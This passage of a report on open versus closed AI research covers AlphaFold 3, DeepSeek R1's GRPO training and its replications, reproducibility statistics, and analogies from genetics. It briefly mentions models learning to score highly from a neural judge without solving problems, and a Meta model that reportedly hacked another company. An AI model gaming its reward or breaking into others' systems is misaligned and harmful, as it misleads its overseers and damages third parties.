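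Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that within an hour scientists began emailing one another to complain that they could neither test nor reproduce the claims. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper, had not seen the code despite repeatedly asking for it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Dunbrack, Wankowicz and other scientists wrote to Nature that the publication fell short of the field's standards of being "usable, scalable, and transparent". More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May, according to Undark.

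DeepMind had argued that the website balanced access for researchers against the company's commercial interests. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to cite biosecurity concerns instead. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* found those concerns understandable but didn't think they justified an exception for a large company. It argued that the work should have appeared only as a preprint until everything needed to reproduce it was public.

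DeepMind responded to the protest, which more than 500 scientists had signed, by promising to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could now download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and they had to apply, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two or three days. The released code was only for running the model, according to *Addendum*, the correction that Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) attached to their paper. Drug companies still could not use AlphaFold 3, and nobody could retrain it with DeepMind's own software.

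### The rebuilds of AlphaFold 3

Well-funded groups had not waited for DeepMind's code. In September 2024, four months after the paper and two months before the code, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a model of the same kind. The company reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of small molecules correctly on the main benchmark, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with its weights and training code, under a licence that allows commercial use. Boltz-1 came out only days after DeepMind's code, so the researchers must have done nearly all the work from the published description.

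The OpenFold group took longer and aimed for a more complete reproduction. It launched a preview of OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, free for companies as well as academics, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The preview matched AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, but the OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold's Biological Structure Prediction Model based on DeepMind's AlphaFold 3* still listed matching it on everything else as future work. *OpenFold3*, a summary of the group's results by the software company Neurosnap, put the preview slightly behind on single proteins and further behind on pairs of proteins. The largest gap was on antibodies and their targets, which matter a great deal for drug development. AlphaFold 3 also did best at placing small molecules, particularly in pockets unlike those in the training data.

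In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an improved version with the training data, training code and evaluation scripts. The consortium described the results as competitive with AlphaFold 3 in most categories. RosettaFold-3, another open model, also came with curated training data, code and weights, but *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* says only that the model narrows the gap with AlphaFold 3.

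The two AlphaFold releases come closest to a comparison of open and closed publication within one line of research. Outsiders began extending AlphaFold 2 almost at once. After AlphaFold 3 came out, a start-up needed four months to build a rough equivalent, and it took nearly two years before anyone could download the OpenFold group's reproduction together with its training data. Several teams spent that time solving the same problem separately, though some of their work was useful in its own right because it gave companies models that DeepMind would not have let them use.

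But the comparison is imperfect and probably understates the harm of secrecy. The teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had learned from AlphaFold 2, whose code they could study for three years. DeepMind also published far more about AlphaFold 3, including pseudocode, than most companies do about a commercial system, and it had trained the model largely on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Without the earlier code, the pseudocode or the archive, four months would hardly have been enough. On the other hand, AlphaFold 3 was a more complicated program with obvious commercial value, so outsiders might have reacted differently to it even if DeepMind had released everything.

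### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

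An earlier standard method, PPO, needs a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult because a long answer may later correct its own mistakes. DeepSeek had published a simpler method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), eleven months before R1. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the score

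A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times, and a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the words of the first and last answers more likely and those of the other two less likely. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the comparison teaches the model nothing.

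The full formula also limits how much any one answer can change the model, and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over a long run.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which saw no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple programs checked mathematical results against known solutions and ran code on test cases. Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network to judge the answers, because models in long training runs learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work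 and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

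### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the method and the weights of R1, R1-Zero and several smaller models. It withheld the training code, the data and most of the settings. Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more. The version published in Nature that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives many of the settings and links to samples of the data. Its supplement describes the full data set with statistics and gives the cost of training R1 as $294,000. That excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

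One of the newly published settings is the limit past which GRPO stops rewarding an increase in the probability of an answer's words. Open implementations commonly set this limit at 1.2 times the old probability, but DeepSeek used 11 times in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. The Nature paper warns that a limit that is too low makes the model worse, and one that is too high can make training unstable. The January paper left out the setting, so outsiders working from it had to discover for themselves that the usual limit was a problem.

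Even the fuller account has gaps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but they list fewer than 90,000 reasoning problems in their description of the reinforcement learning data. The list may describe R1's data rather than R1-Zero's, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check without the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* also questions Guo and colleagues' claims about cost, and argues that journals should require structured documentation of training data.

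The missing data also left a dispute unresolved. In January 2025 the media reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its underlying model contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another referee, could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs. The best evidence in DeepSeek's favour was other labs' replications, which suggested that the method worked well enough without such copying.

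### Rebuilding R1

Outside groups tried to reproduce R1 in two ways. The cheaper was distillation, which means having R1 solve thousands of problems and training a smaller model to imitate its solutions. This is possible only with access to R1, and the public weights let anyone run it as often as they could afford. The harder way was to repeat the reinforcement learning from an ordinary language model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, collected the results. These are some of the scores on the 2024 AIME, with DeepSeek's own models for comparison:

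| Model | How its makers trained it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% |
| VAPO | Reinforcement learning only | 60.4% |
| OpenThoughts, 32B | Imitating R1's solutions | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | Imitating R1's solutions | 72.6% |
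| Light-R1, 32B | Imitating R1's solutions | 73.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled model | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | DeepSeek's complete procedure | 79.8% |

The DAPO and VAPO models and those marked 32B have 32 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for R1. Within about three months, several groups had done better than DeepSeek with pure reinforcement learning at this size. Skywork almost matched the full R1, but it started from weights that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions.

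Small differences in the table mean little. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the scores come from each group's own paper. Many groups also trained on overlapping collections of public problems. Of the distillation projects, only Light-R1 and LIMO reported removing test questions from their training data. The Light-R1 team found that questions from MATH500, another common test, had leaked into several public datasets.

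Some claims of success were too generous. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) says that OpenThinker-32B, trained on the OpenThoughts data, matched or surpassed DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues collected, it trailed on both the AIME and MATH500. The result was still remarkable, given that OpenThinker-32B was trained on 114,000 examples and DeepSeek's model on 800,000. LIMO used only 817 examples and reached 57.1% on the AIME.

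The groups that repeated the reinforcement learning also improved it. ByteDance's DAPO team found that the model's answers to a question could become nearly identical, which left it with little to learn from. They raised the upper limit on changes in probability, a milder version of a setting DeepSeek had used but not yet published. They also skipped questions where all the answers were right or all were wrong. Another group found that dividing scores by their standard deviation gives too much influence to very easy and very hard questions. A correct answer scores +3.87 if it is the only one right out of sixteen, compared with +1 if half are right. Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes that division.

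GRPO itself was not essential. Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO, and DeepSeek found in its own tests that PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning of one setting. The more important lesson, which an outsider could learn from the paper alone, was that checking final answers automatically on a large supply of suitably difficult problems was enough to produce long and effective reasoning.

None of the replications that Zhang and colleagues analysed repeated the training at R1's full size. Those that used reinforcement learning ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and most started from Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had made public. The largest distilled model had 72 billion weights. No one could recover DeepSeek's exact data either. Outsiders reproduced the method and much of the performance on mathematics, but most of the replications left out the writing,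 conversation and other general tasks that R1 had also learned from.

The method spread anyway. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have taken some inspiration from R1. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (January 2026) used GRPO to train a language model on Go and already described the method as widely used. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) used the same right-or-wrong rewards to study how the difficulty of questions affects what a model learns.

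### Who can use a paper, and who needs the weights

A good paper was often all that a rival with enough money and expertise needed to reproduce a method. Chai Discovery matched AlphaFold 3's main result without DeepMind's code, and ByteDance improved on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning without DeepSeek's data or settings. Withholding code delayed such rivals by a few months at most. The delay was longer for people who could not afford to rebuild the system, such as a structural biologist who wanted to test AlphaFold 3 on an unusual protein, or a student who could fine-tune BERT on one GPU but not train it on 64 chips.

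Releasing code and weights therefore does more to widen participation than to inform the strongest competitors. A company that publishes a detailed paper but keeps the code secret gives its rivals most of what they need and loses everyone else's help, which weakens the commercial case for doing so. To protect a method, a company has to withhold the paper too, as OpenAI did with o1, and that protection lasted only until DeepSeek found its own method.

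These three cases are famous successes, however, and their papers were unusually informative. There is less record of methods that outsiders tried and failed to rebuild, so the cases can't show how often a paper is enough to rebuild a method, or how much publication speeds up the field.

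## What measurements say about openness and the pace of research

Researchers have counted how many AI papers come with code, how many report results that outsiders could reproduce, and how often other papers cite them. These counts can show that sharing and research grew together, but not that one caused the other. The best evidence on cause comes from genetics, where two changes in access to research materials worked almost like experiments.

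### How many papers outsiders could repeat

Shared code is most useful when outsiders can also get the data. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64% between 2014 and 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Their definition of open data is generous, since it includes papers that train on a well-known public dataset such as ImageNet, even if the team releases no data of its own. They also count a paper as having open code if it mentions a link, whether or not the link works.

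From these shares Coakley and colleagues estimate reproducibility, the ability of independent researchers to reach a paper's conclusions from what its authors shared. They took two success rates from an earlier replication study: 86% for papers with code and open data, and 33% for papers with open data only. In 2024, 64% of papers belonged to the better-documented group and 27% had open data only, so the estimate is

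0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The remaining 9% used private data and add nothing to the sum. The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. Nobody reran any 2024 papers to get these figures. Coakley and colleagues assume that code helps, so the estimate rises whenever more papers share it. The only evidence for this assumption is the two success rates, which come from just 22 papers.

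That earlier study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the thirty needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the others, without contacting the authors, and at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers with code and data and 5 of the 15 with data only. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

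A paper could also count as partly reproduced on very little evidence. One of the five without code contained 68 experiments. Gundersen and colleagues completed eight, and only one agreed with the original. One of the six with code counted because of one experiment out of ten. The team ran about 24 of the 31 experiments in the seventh paper with code, but it failed because none of the results matched.

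Lack of time was among the recorded causes for ten of the fifteen papers without code. The success rates therefore reflect how far an outsider can get in a working week as much as whether the papers were right. The former may be more useful for understanding the pace of research. Gundersen and colleagues also found that untidy or incomplete code was about as helpful as well-documented code, while poorly described data usually led to failure. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't delay a release just to clean up their code.

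Raff's success rate of 63%, from rebuilding 255 papers from scratch, is nearly twice the 33% that Gundersen and colleagues achieved without code. The two projects used different papers and different rules, which shows how much the choice of replication study matters. The table repeats the calculation with Raff's rate, and with the ends of the 95% confidence intervals for 6 out of 7 and 5 out of 15:

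| Assumed success rate with code and data, and with data only | Estimate for 2014 | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% and 33% (as published) | 28% | 64% |
| 49% and 15% (low ends of the intervals) | 14% | 35% |
| 97% and 58% (high ends) | 44% | 78% |
| 86% and 63% (Raff's rate for papers without code) | 45% | 72% |

Reproducibility improves in every row, but the 2024 rate could have been anywhere from about a third to more than three-quarters. Famous papers from 2012 to 2016 also may not be representative of ordinary papers from 2024. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is highly uncertain. They mention an older project in which researchers looked at 601 computer science papers that shared their code and could run the code for only 48% of them.

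### Checklists and company papers

Several conferences tried to improve reporting by giving authors a checklist of what to include. NeurIPS introduced the first in 2019, and ICML and two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, followed between 2021 and 2023. ICLR added an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven practices at each of the five conferences, including sharing code, using open data and describing the hardware, and compared the yearly growth in each practice's use before and after the change. Growth sped up in 15 of the 35 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

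Five of the 15 were at NeurIPS. The share of its papers that described the hardware had been growing by 0.8 percentage points a year, and afterwards grew by 11.7. The share with code rose by about 5 points a year both before and after. The test is slightly biased against checklists, because a practice that most authors already follow has less room to grow. But code sharing had been rising steadily for years before any of these conferences had a checklist, so formal rules can't have started the trend.

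Until 2017, papers by academics alone usually documented more of the seven practices than papers with at least one company author. From 2018 the company papers documented more, although the difference between the groups over the whole period is small enough to be due to chance. The companies' share of papers fell from a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found a similar pattern at AAAI and IJCAI, where the share of papers written jointly by company and academic researchers grew from 2018 and began to fall after 2020 or 2021.

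Coakley and colleagues suggest that these two trends are connected. Companies may now submit mainly work that resembles academic research or no longer gives them an advantage, and they can easily share the code for such work. A lab can therefore appear more open while withholding more of its research. Suppose a lab writes 100 papers a year and releases code with 50 of them. If it stops publishing the 40 most valuable papers, 30 of which would have come without code, it still publishes 60, 40 of them with code. Its rate of code sharing rises from 50% to 67%. Someone who counts only published papers can't tell this apart from real progress towards openness.

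### What citations measure

If open research from companies speeds up the field, other researchers should be using it, and citations are the usual evidence of use. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, mostly relying on the acknowledgements to find out who had paid for each one. Companies had funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These shares are probably too low, because researchers employed by a company may not mention its money at all, and their papers can then count as unfunded. For papers from 2018 to 2022, the citations were:

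| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public and non-profit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None found | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages are misleading because the citation threshold differed between groups. Each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The threshold was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for those with other funding, so a paper with 700 citations counted as highly cited if a company funded it but not if it had other funding. The threshold tends to rise with the size of the group, which lowers the percentage for larger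 groups even if their papers are just as good.

Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as insular and biased towards recent work, but the differences are small. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, and the other two groups showed an even stronger preference for papers from their own group. The work that company-funded papers cited was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers. Funding and citations are linked, but only weakly. The reported correlation of 0.133 corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they state.

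More citations don't necessarily mean more progress. Gnewuch and colleagues give PyTorch as an example of a company-funded tool that researchers cite often. Researchers cite the PyTorch paper because they used PyTorch, and if they had used another framework, they would have cited that one. Companies also recruit well-known scientists and can afford expensive experiments, and either can attract citations whether or not the work is open.

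Computing power may account for some of the difference. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to be cited more. But most papers don't report how many GPUs were used, and a famous university may attract both GPUs and citations.

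The same data show more clearly how much researchers depend on models that others have trained. Accepted papers typically used four GPUs, far too few to train a leading language model from scratch. About 85% of the papers adapted or studied models after their initial training, and the models they used most were Meta's open-weight Llama models. Closed models such as GPT were also common. They would have been adequate for some of this work, such as testing how well a model answers questions, but much less useful to researchers who wanted to change the weights.

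### Genes that Celera controlled

The ideal test of whether restrictions slow research would impose them at random. The race to sequence the human genome came fairly close. The public Human Genome Project put its sequences online within 24 hours. Its rival, the company Celera, published a draft genome in 2001 that included 1,682 genes the public project hadn't yet sequenced. Anyone could view these sequences, and academics could use them for free in non-commercial research, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for the data. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

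Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with other genes also sequenced in 2001. By 2009 there were on average 1.2 new papers about each Celera gene and 2.1 about each of the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Celera's restrictions can't explain the whole gap. The public project had deliberately begun with genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. After Williams accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the shortfall in papers and tests was 20% to 30%.

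Williams then followed the same genes over time, which removes any fixed difference in importance between genes. Once a Celera gene became public, scientists published about 0.11 more papers a year on it than otherwise expected. The increase came in the first year and lasted, so researchers had not simply been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended.

The most informative comparison for the pace of research uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications give no sign that it chose the better ones first. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon became similar. But several years later, scientists had still found possible links to diseases or other traits for fewer of the genes in the 2003 group. The data are consistent with one more year of restriction putting research on a gene permanently one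 year behind.

The public may still have been better off with Celera. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. If competition made the whole genome available sooner, that could outweigh the research lost on 6% of the genes. Celera might never have competed if it couldn't sell its data. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to make its data free, which would have rewarded the company without the restrictions.

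### Mice that became easier to use

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied what happened when DuPont loosened its control over two methods for engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. DuPont held the rights to both, and academics had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

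Scientists who use a particular kind of mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. Murray and colleagues compared citations of those papers for 130 mice covered by the agreements and 2,041 others, before and after the change. The agreements raised yearly citations by an estimated 30%. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years after an adjustment period to 43% later.

Many of the additional citations came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%. Citations by those who had cited it before rose by 13%, an increase that could be due to chance. Murray and colleagues also counted subject keywords to see whether people were using the mice for new purposes. Keywords that had never appeared in connection with a mouse became 26% more common, while familiar keywords did not increase. High access costs had apparently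 kept out people who wanted to try something unusual with a mouse and couldn't be sure it would work.

In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the creation of new engineered mice, although easier access could have made inventing them less rewarding. The agreements applied only to publicly funded research, however, so DuPont could presumably still charge companies. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if an inventor gave up all commercial rights.

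### How far the results carry over to AI

Both studies examine restrictions on using research materials, Celera's genes and DuPont's mice, that scientists could read about all along. The closest parallel in AI is a model with a public paper and limited access to the weights, such as AlphaFold 3. Williams's results suggest that restrictions on commercial use can reduce research even when academics have free access. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a company keeps a method entirely secret, because Celera's competitors knew what it had and when they would get it.

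A scientist who needs a particular gene can't replace it with another, while an AI researcher can often use a similar model or framework. Restrictions on any one AI model should therefore do less damage. But a one-year delay matters more in AI than in genetics, because a leading model can be out of date within a year. Without a comparable study in AI, it isn't clear which difference matters more, so the 20% to 30% from genetics shouldn't be applied to AI models.

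The studies may also overstate the loss to science as a whole, because researchers who avoid one gene or mouse can study another. Suppose scientists would have written 100 papers on each of two groups of genes, but restrictions on one group lead them to move ten papers to the other. The restricted group then has 90 papers and the open group 110, so the restrictions appear to have reduced research by 18%, even though the total is still 200. Some research was probably lost and some merely moved, but neither study shows exactly how much.

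Yue and Nagle studied PyTorch with a method similar to Murray and colleagues', but they measured the effect of giving up control, so their results can't show how valuable access was.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Another approach is to list the inventions that improved language models and check whether they were public. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to more computation and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. Even if every better algorithm had depended on open publication, openness would directly explain less than half of the progress. It may also have had an indirect effect, because published research showing that larger models worked better gave companies more reason to buy chips.

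Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms still reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

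Two other inventions became more valuable as models grew. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The second invention was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. Developers had been spending most of any extra computation on larger models, but DeepMind's researchers found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training data in equal proportion.

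Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the models of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 1,300. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where 1,300 is 88% of the way from 1 to 3,360. Google published the Transformer and DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling, both in papers that anyone could read.

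Gundlach and colleagues could only test methods they knew about, so their results don't show that open research produced 88% of algorithmic progress. Any equally good methods that companies kept secret would be missing from the 3,360 and might explain part of the gap between that figure and 22,000. Better training data, which they left out as too uncertain to measure, could also explain part of it. Or there may be no gap, since they cite a critic who thinks the 22,000 could be about ten times too high. The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

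A complete list of inventions would show where each one came from, but not how much publishing it sped up research. Publishing the Transformer sped up the field by however long another lab would have taken to invent something similar, which might have been one year or ten. The results suggest that publishing a method doesn't benefit everyone equally. A method that saves the most computation in very large models is worth most to the companies that can afford to train them, even if anyone can read the paper.

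### Research without PyTorch

The value of free software also depends on what people would otherwise have used. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses it had to write its own replacement, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. Both figures cover software of all kinds, and neither measures research. The larger one is a poor guide to the value of any single project. If PyTorch disappeared, most companies would switch to an existing framework rather than write their own.

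Without PyTorch, researchers would still have had define-by-run alternatives, first in Chainer and later in TensorFlow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical experiment takes a researcher 20 hours of work in PyTorch, 25 in TensorFlow and 200 without any framework. PyTorch then saves 180 hours compared with having no framework. Only 5 of those hours are due to PyTorch itself, because TensorFlow would have saved the other 175.

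Even the smaller figure is hard to estimate, because the frameworks influenced one another. Without competition from PyTorch, TensorFlow might have kept declared graphs for longer, and the same experiment might have taken 30 hours. Researchers might also have stayed split between several frameworks and spent more time converting one another's code. But the engineers and volunteers who built PyTorch might have improved Chainer instead.

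All of these alternatives were open source, so imagining history without PyTorch would help estimate the value of one good framework, not the value of openness. Estimating the value of openness would require imagining that Google, Facebook and Preferred Networks had all kept their frameworks private. Universities would still have had Torch, Theano and Caffe, but with far fewer paid engineers to maintain them. No large group of AI researchers has worked under such conditions, so today's researchers have no comparison group.

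Smaller effects would be easier to measure. A conference could find authors willing to share their code, pick half of them at random to release it immediately, and ask the rest to wait a year. Measuring how soon other researchers built on each paper would show how much getting the code a year earlier speeds up later work. But the experiment would miss any benefit that appears only when almost everyone shares, such as being able to combine code from dozens of papers in one experiment.

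## The arguments for openness in breakthrough research

Defenders of openness argue mainly from how discoveries happen and who ought to control them, because no study has isolated its effect on AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined many of these arguments in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

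### More groups, more ideas

One lab can follow up only some of its researchers' ideas. If it publishes, other groups can try the rest, and they waste less time repeating finished work. If each idea has a 2% chance of leading to a breakthrough, a lab that tries ten ideas has an 18% chance of at least one success, while fifty groups that each try a different idea have a 64% chance between them.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open OLMo models, gives Gated DeltaNet as a recent example in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Academics did much of the work behind this design, which was published in late 2024 and replaces some of a Transformer's attention with a calculation that takes less computation on long texts. By mid-2026, Alibaba's Qwen models and Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used related designs. Moonshot says that its new design, together with better data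 and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor in turning computation into performance.

Critics reply that most groups can't afford the experiments that now matter most. If only three groups can each test an idea, the chance in the example above falls to 6%. Lambert once joked to Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand high-end GPUs, and they were shocked. Accepted academic papers on large models typically use four GPUs. Gated DeltaNet is only a partial answer to the objection, because researchers could test it in small models before any company paid for a large one. An idea that works only in large models would be much harder for a university to discover.

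Shared code can also make the groups less independent, so fifty groups may try far fewer than fifty different ideas. Bostrom compares open-source development to a coral reef, which grows by small additions, and warns that developers may keep improving a mediocre design when a better one would require starting again.

### Outside checks on errors and safety

Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. A translation program that makes mistakes soon embarrasses its makers, but a dangerous flaw may stay hidden until it does harm. Outsiders are less likely to share a lab's optimism. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about making someone else's product more powerful. But outsiders with access can also improve a system's abilities, so openness helps safety only if it attracts proportionally more safety work. Bostrom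 adds that outside participation could have the opposite effect at an unusually careful lab.

Mark Zuckerberg similarly argues in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws, fix them and install the latest version.

A lab could get many of these benefits without releasing anything to the public, for example by letting selected auditors examine the weights. Zuckerberg also proposes that labs give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) so that engineers can prepare critical systems before the model comes out. Bostrom favours letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans where this doesn't reveal too many technical secrets.

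Such access works well for questions that someone has already thought to ask, but it depends on the company's consent. Even a referee for Nature couldn't get AlphaFold 3's code, and DeepMind probably wouldn't have known to invite the programmers who found a new use for AlphaFold 2. On the other hand, an auditor with private access to DeepSeek's training data might have settled whether R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs, a question that publishing the weights left open.

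### Keeping power dispersed

When OpenAI began in 2015, its co-founder Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought the fear of concentrated power was justified, although AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be.

Zuckerberg bases the main argument of his essay on this fear. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to business and computer security, and concludes that people and institutions with competing interests will keep one another in check. On this view, the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to keep the powerful models they train for themselves. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg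 writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

Zuckerberg mostly promises access to personal agents, free or as cheap as possible, rather than the models themselves. He writes only that Meta will resume publishing "some open source models soon". Meta would keep most of the control rights. A model that people can download and modify does more to help them check the power of large companies than a free service that its owner can change or withdraw.

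Downloadable models may not spread power evenly. Bostrom argues that once everyone has the same algorithms, those with more computing power and data have the advantage, so influence depends more on existing wealth.

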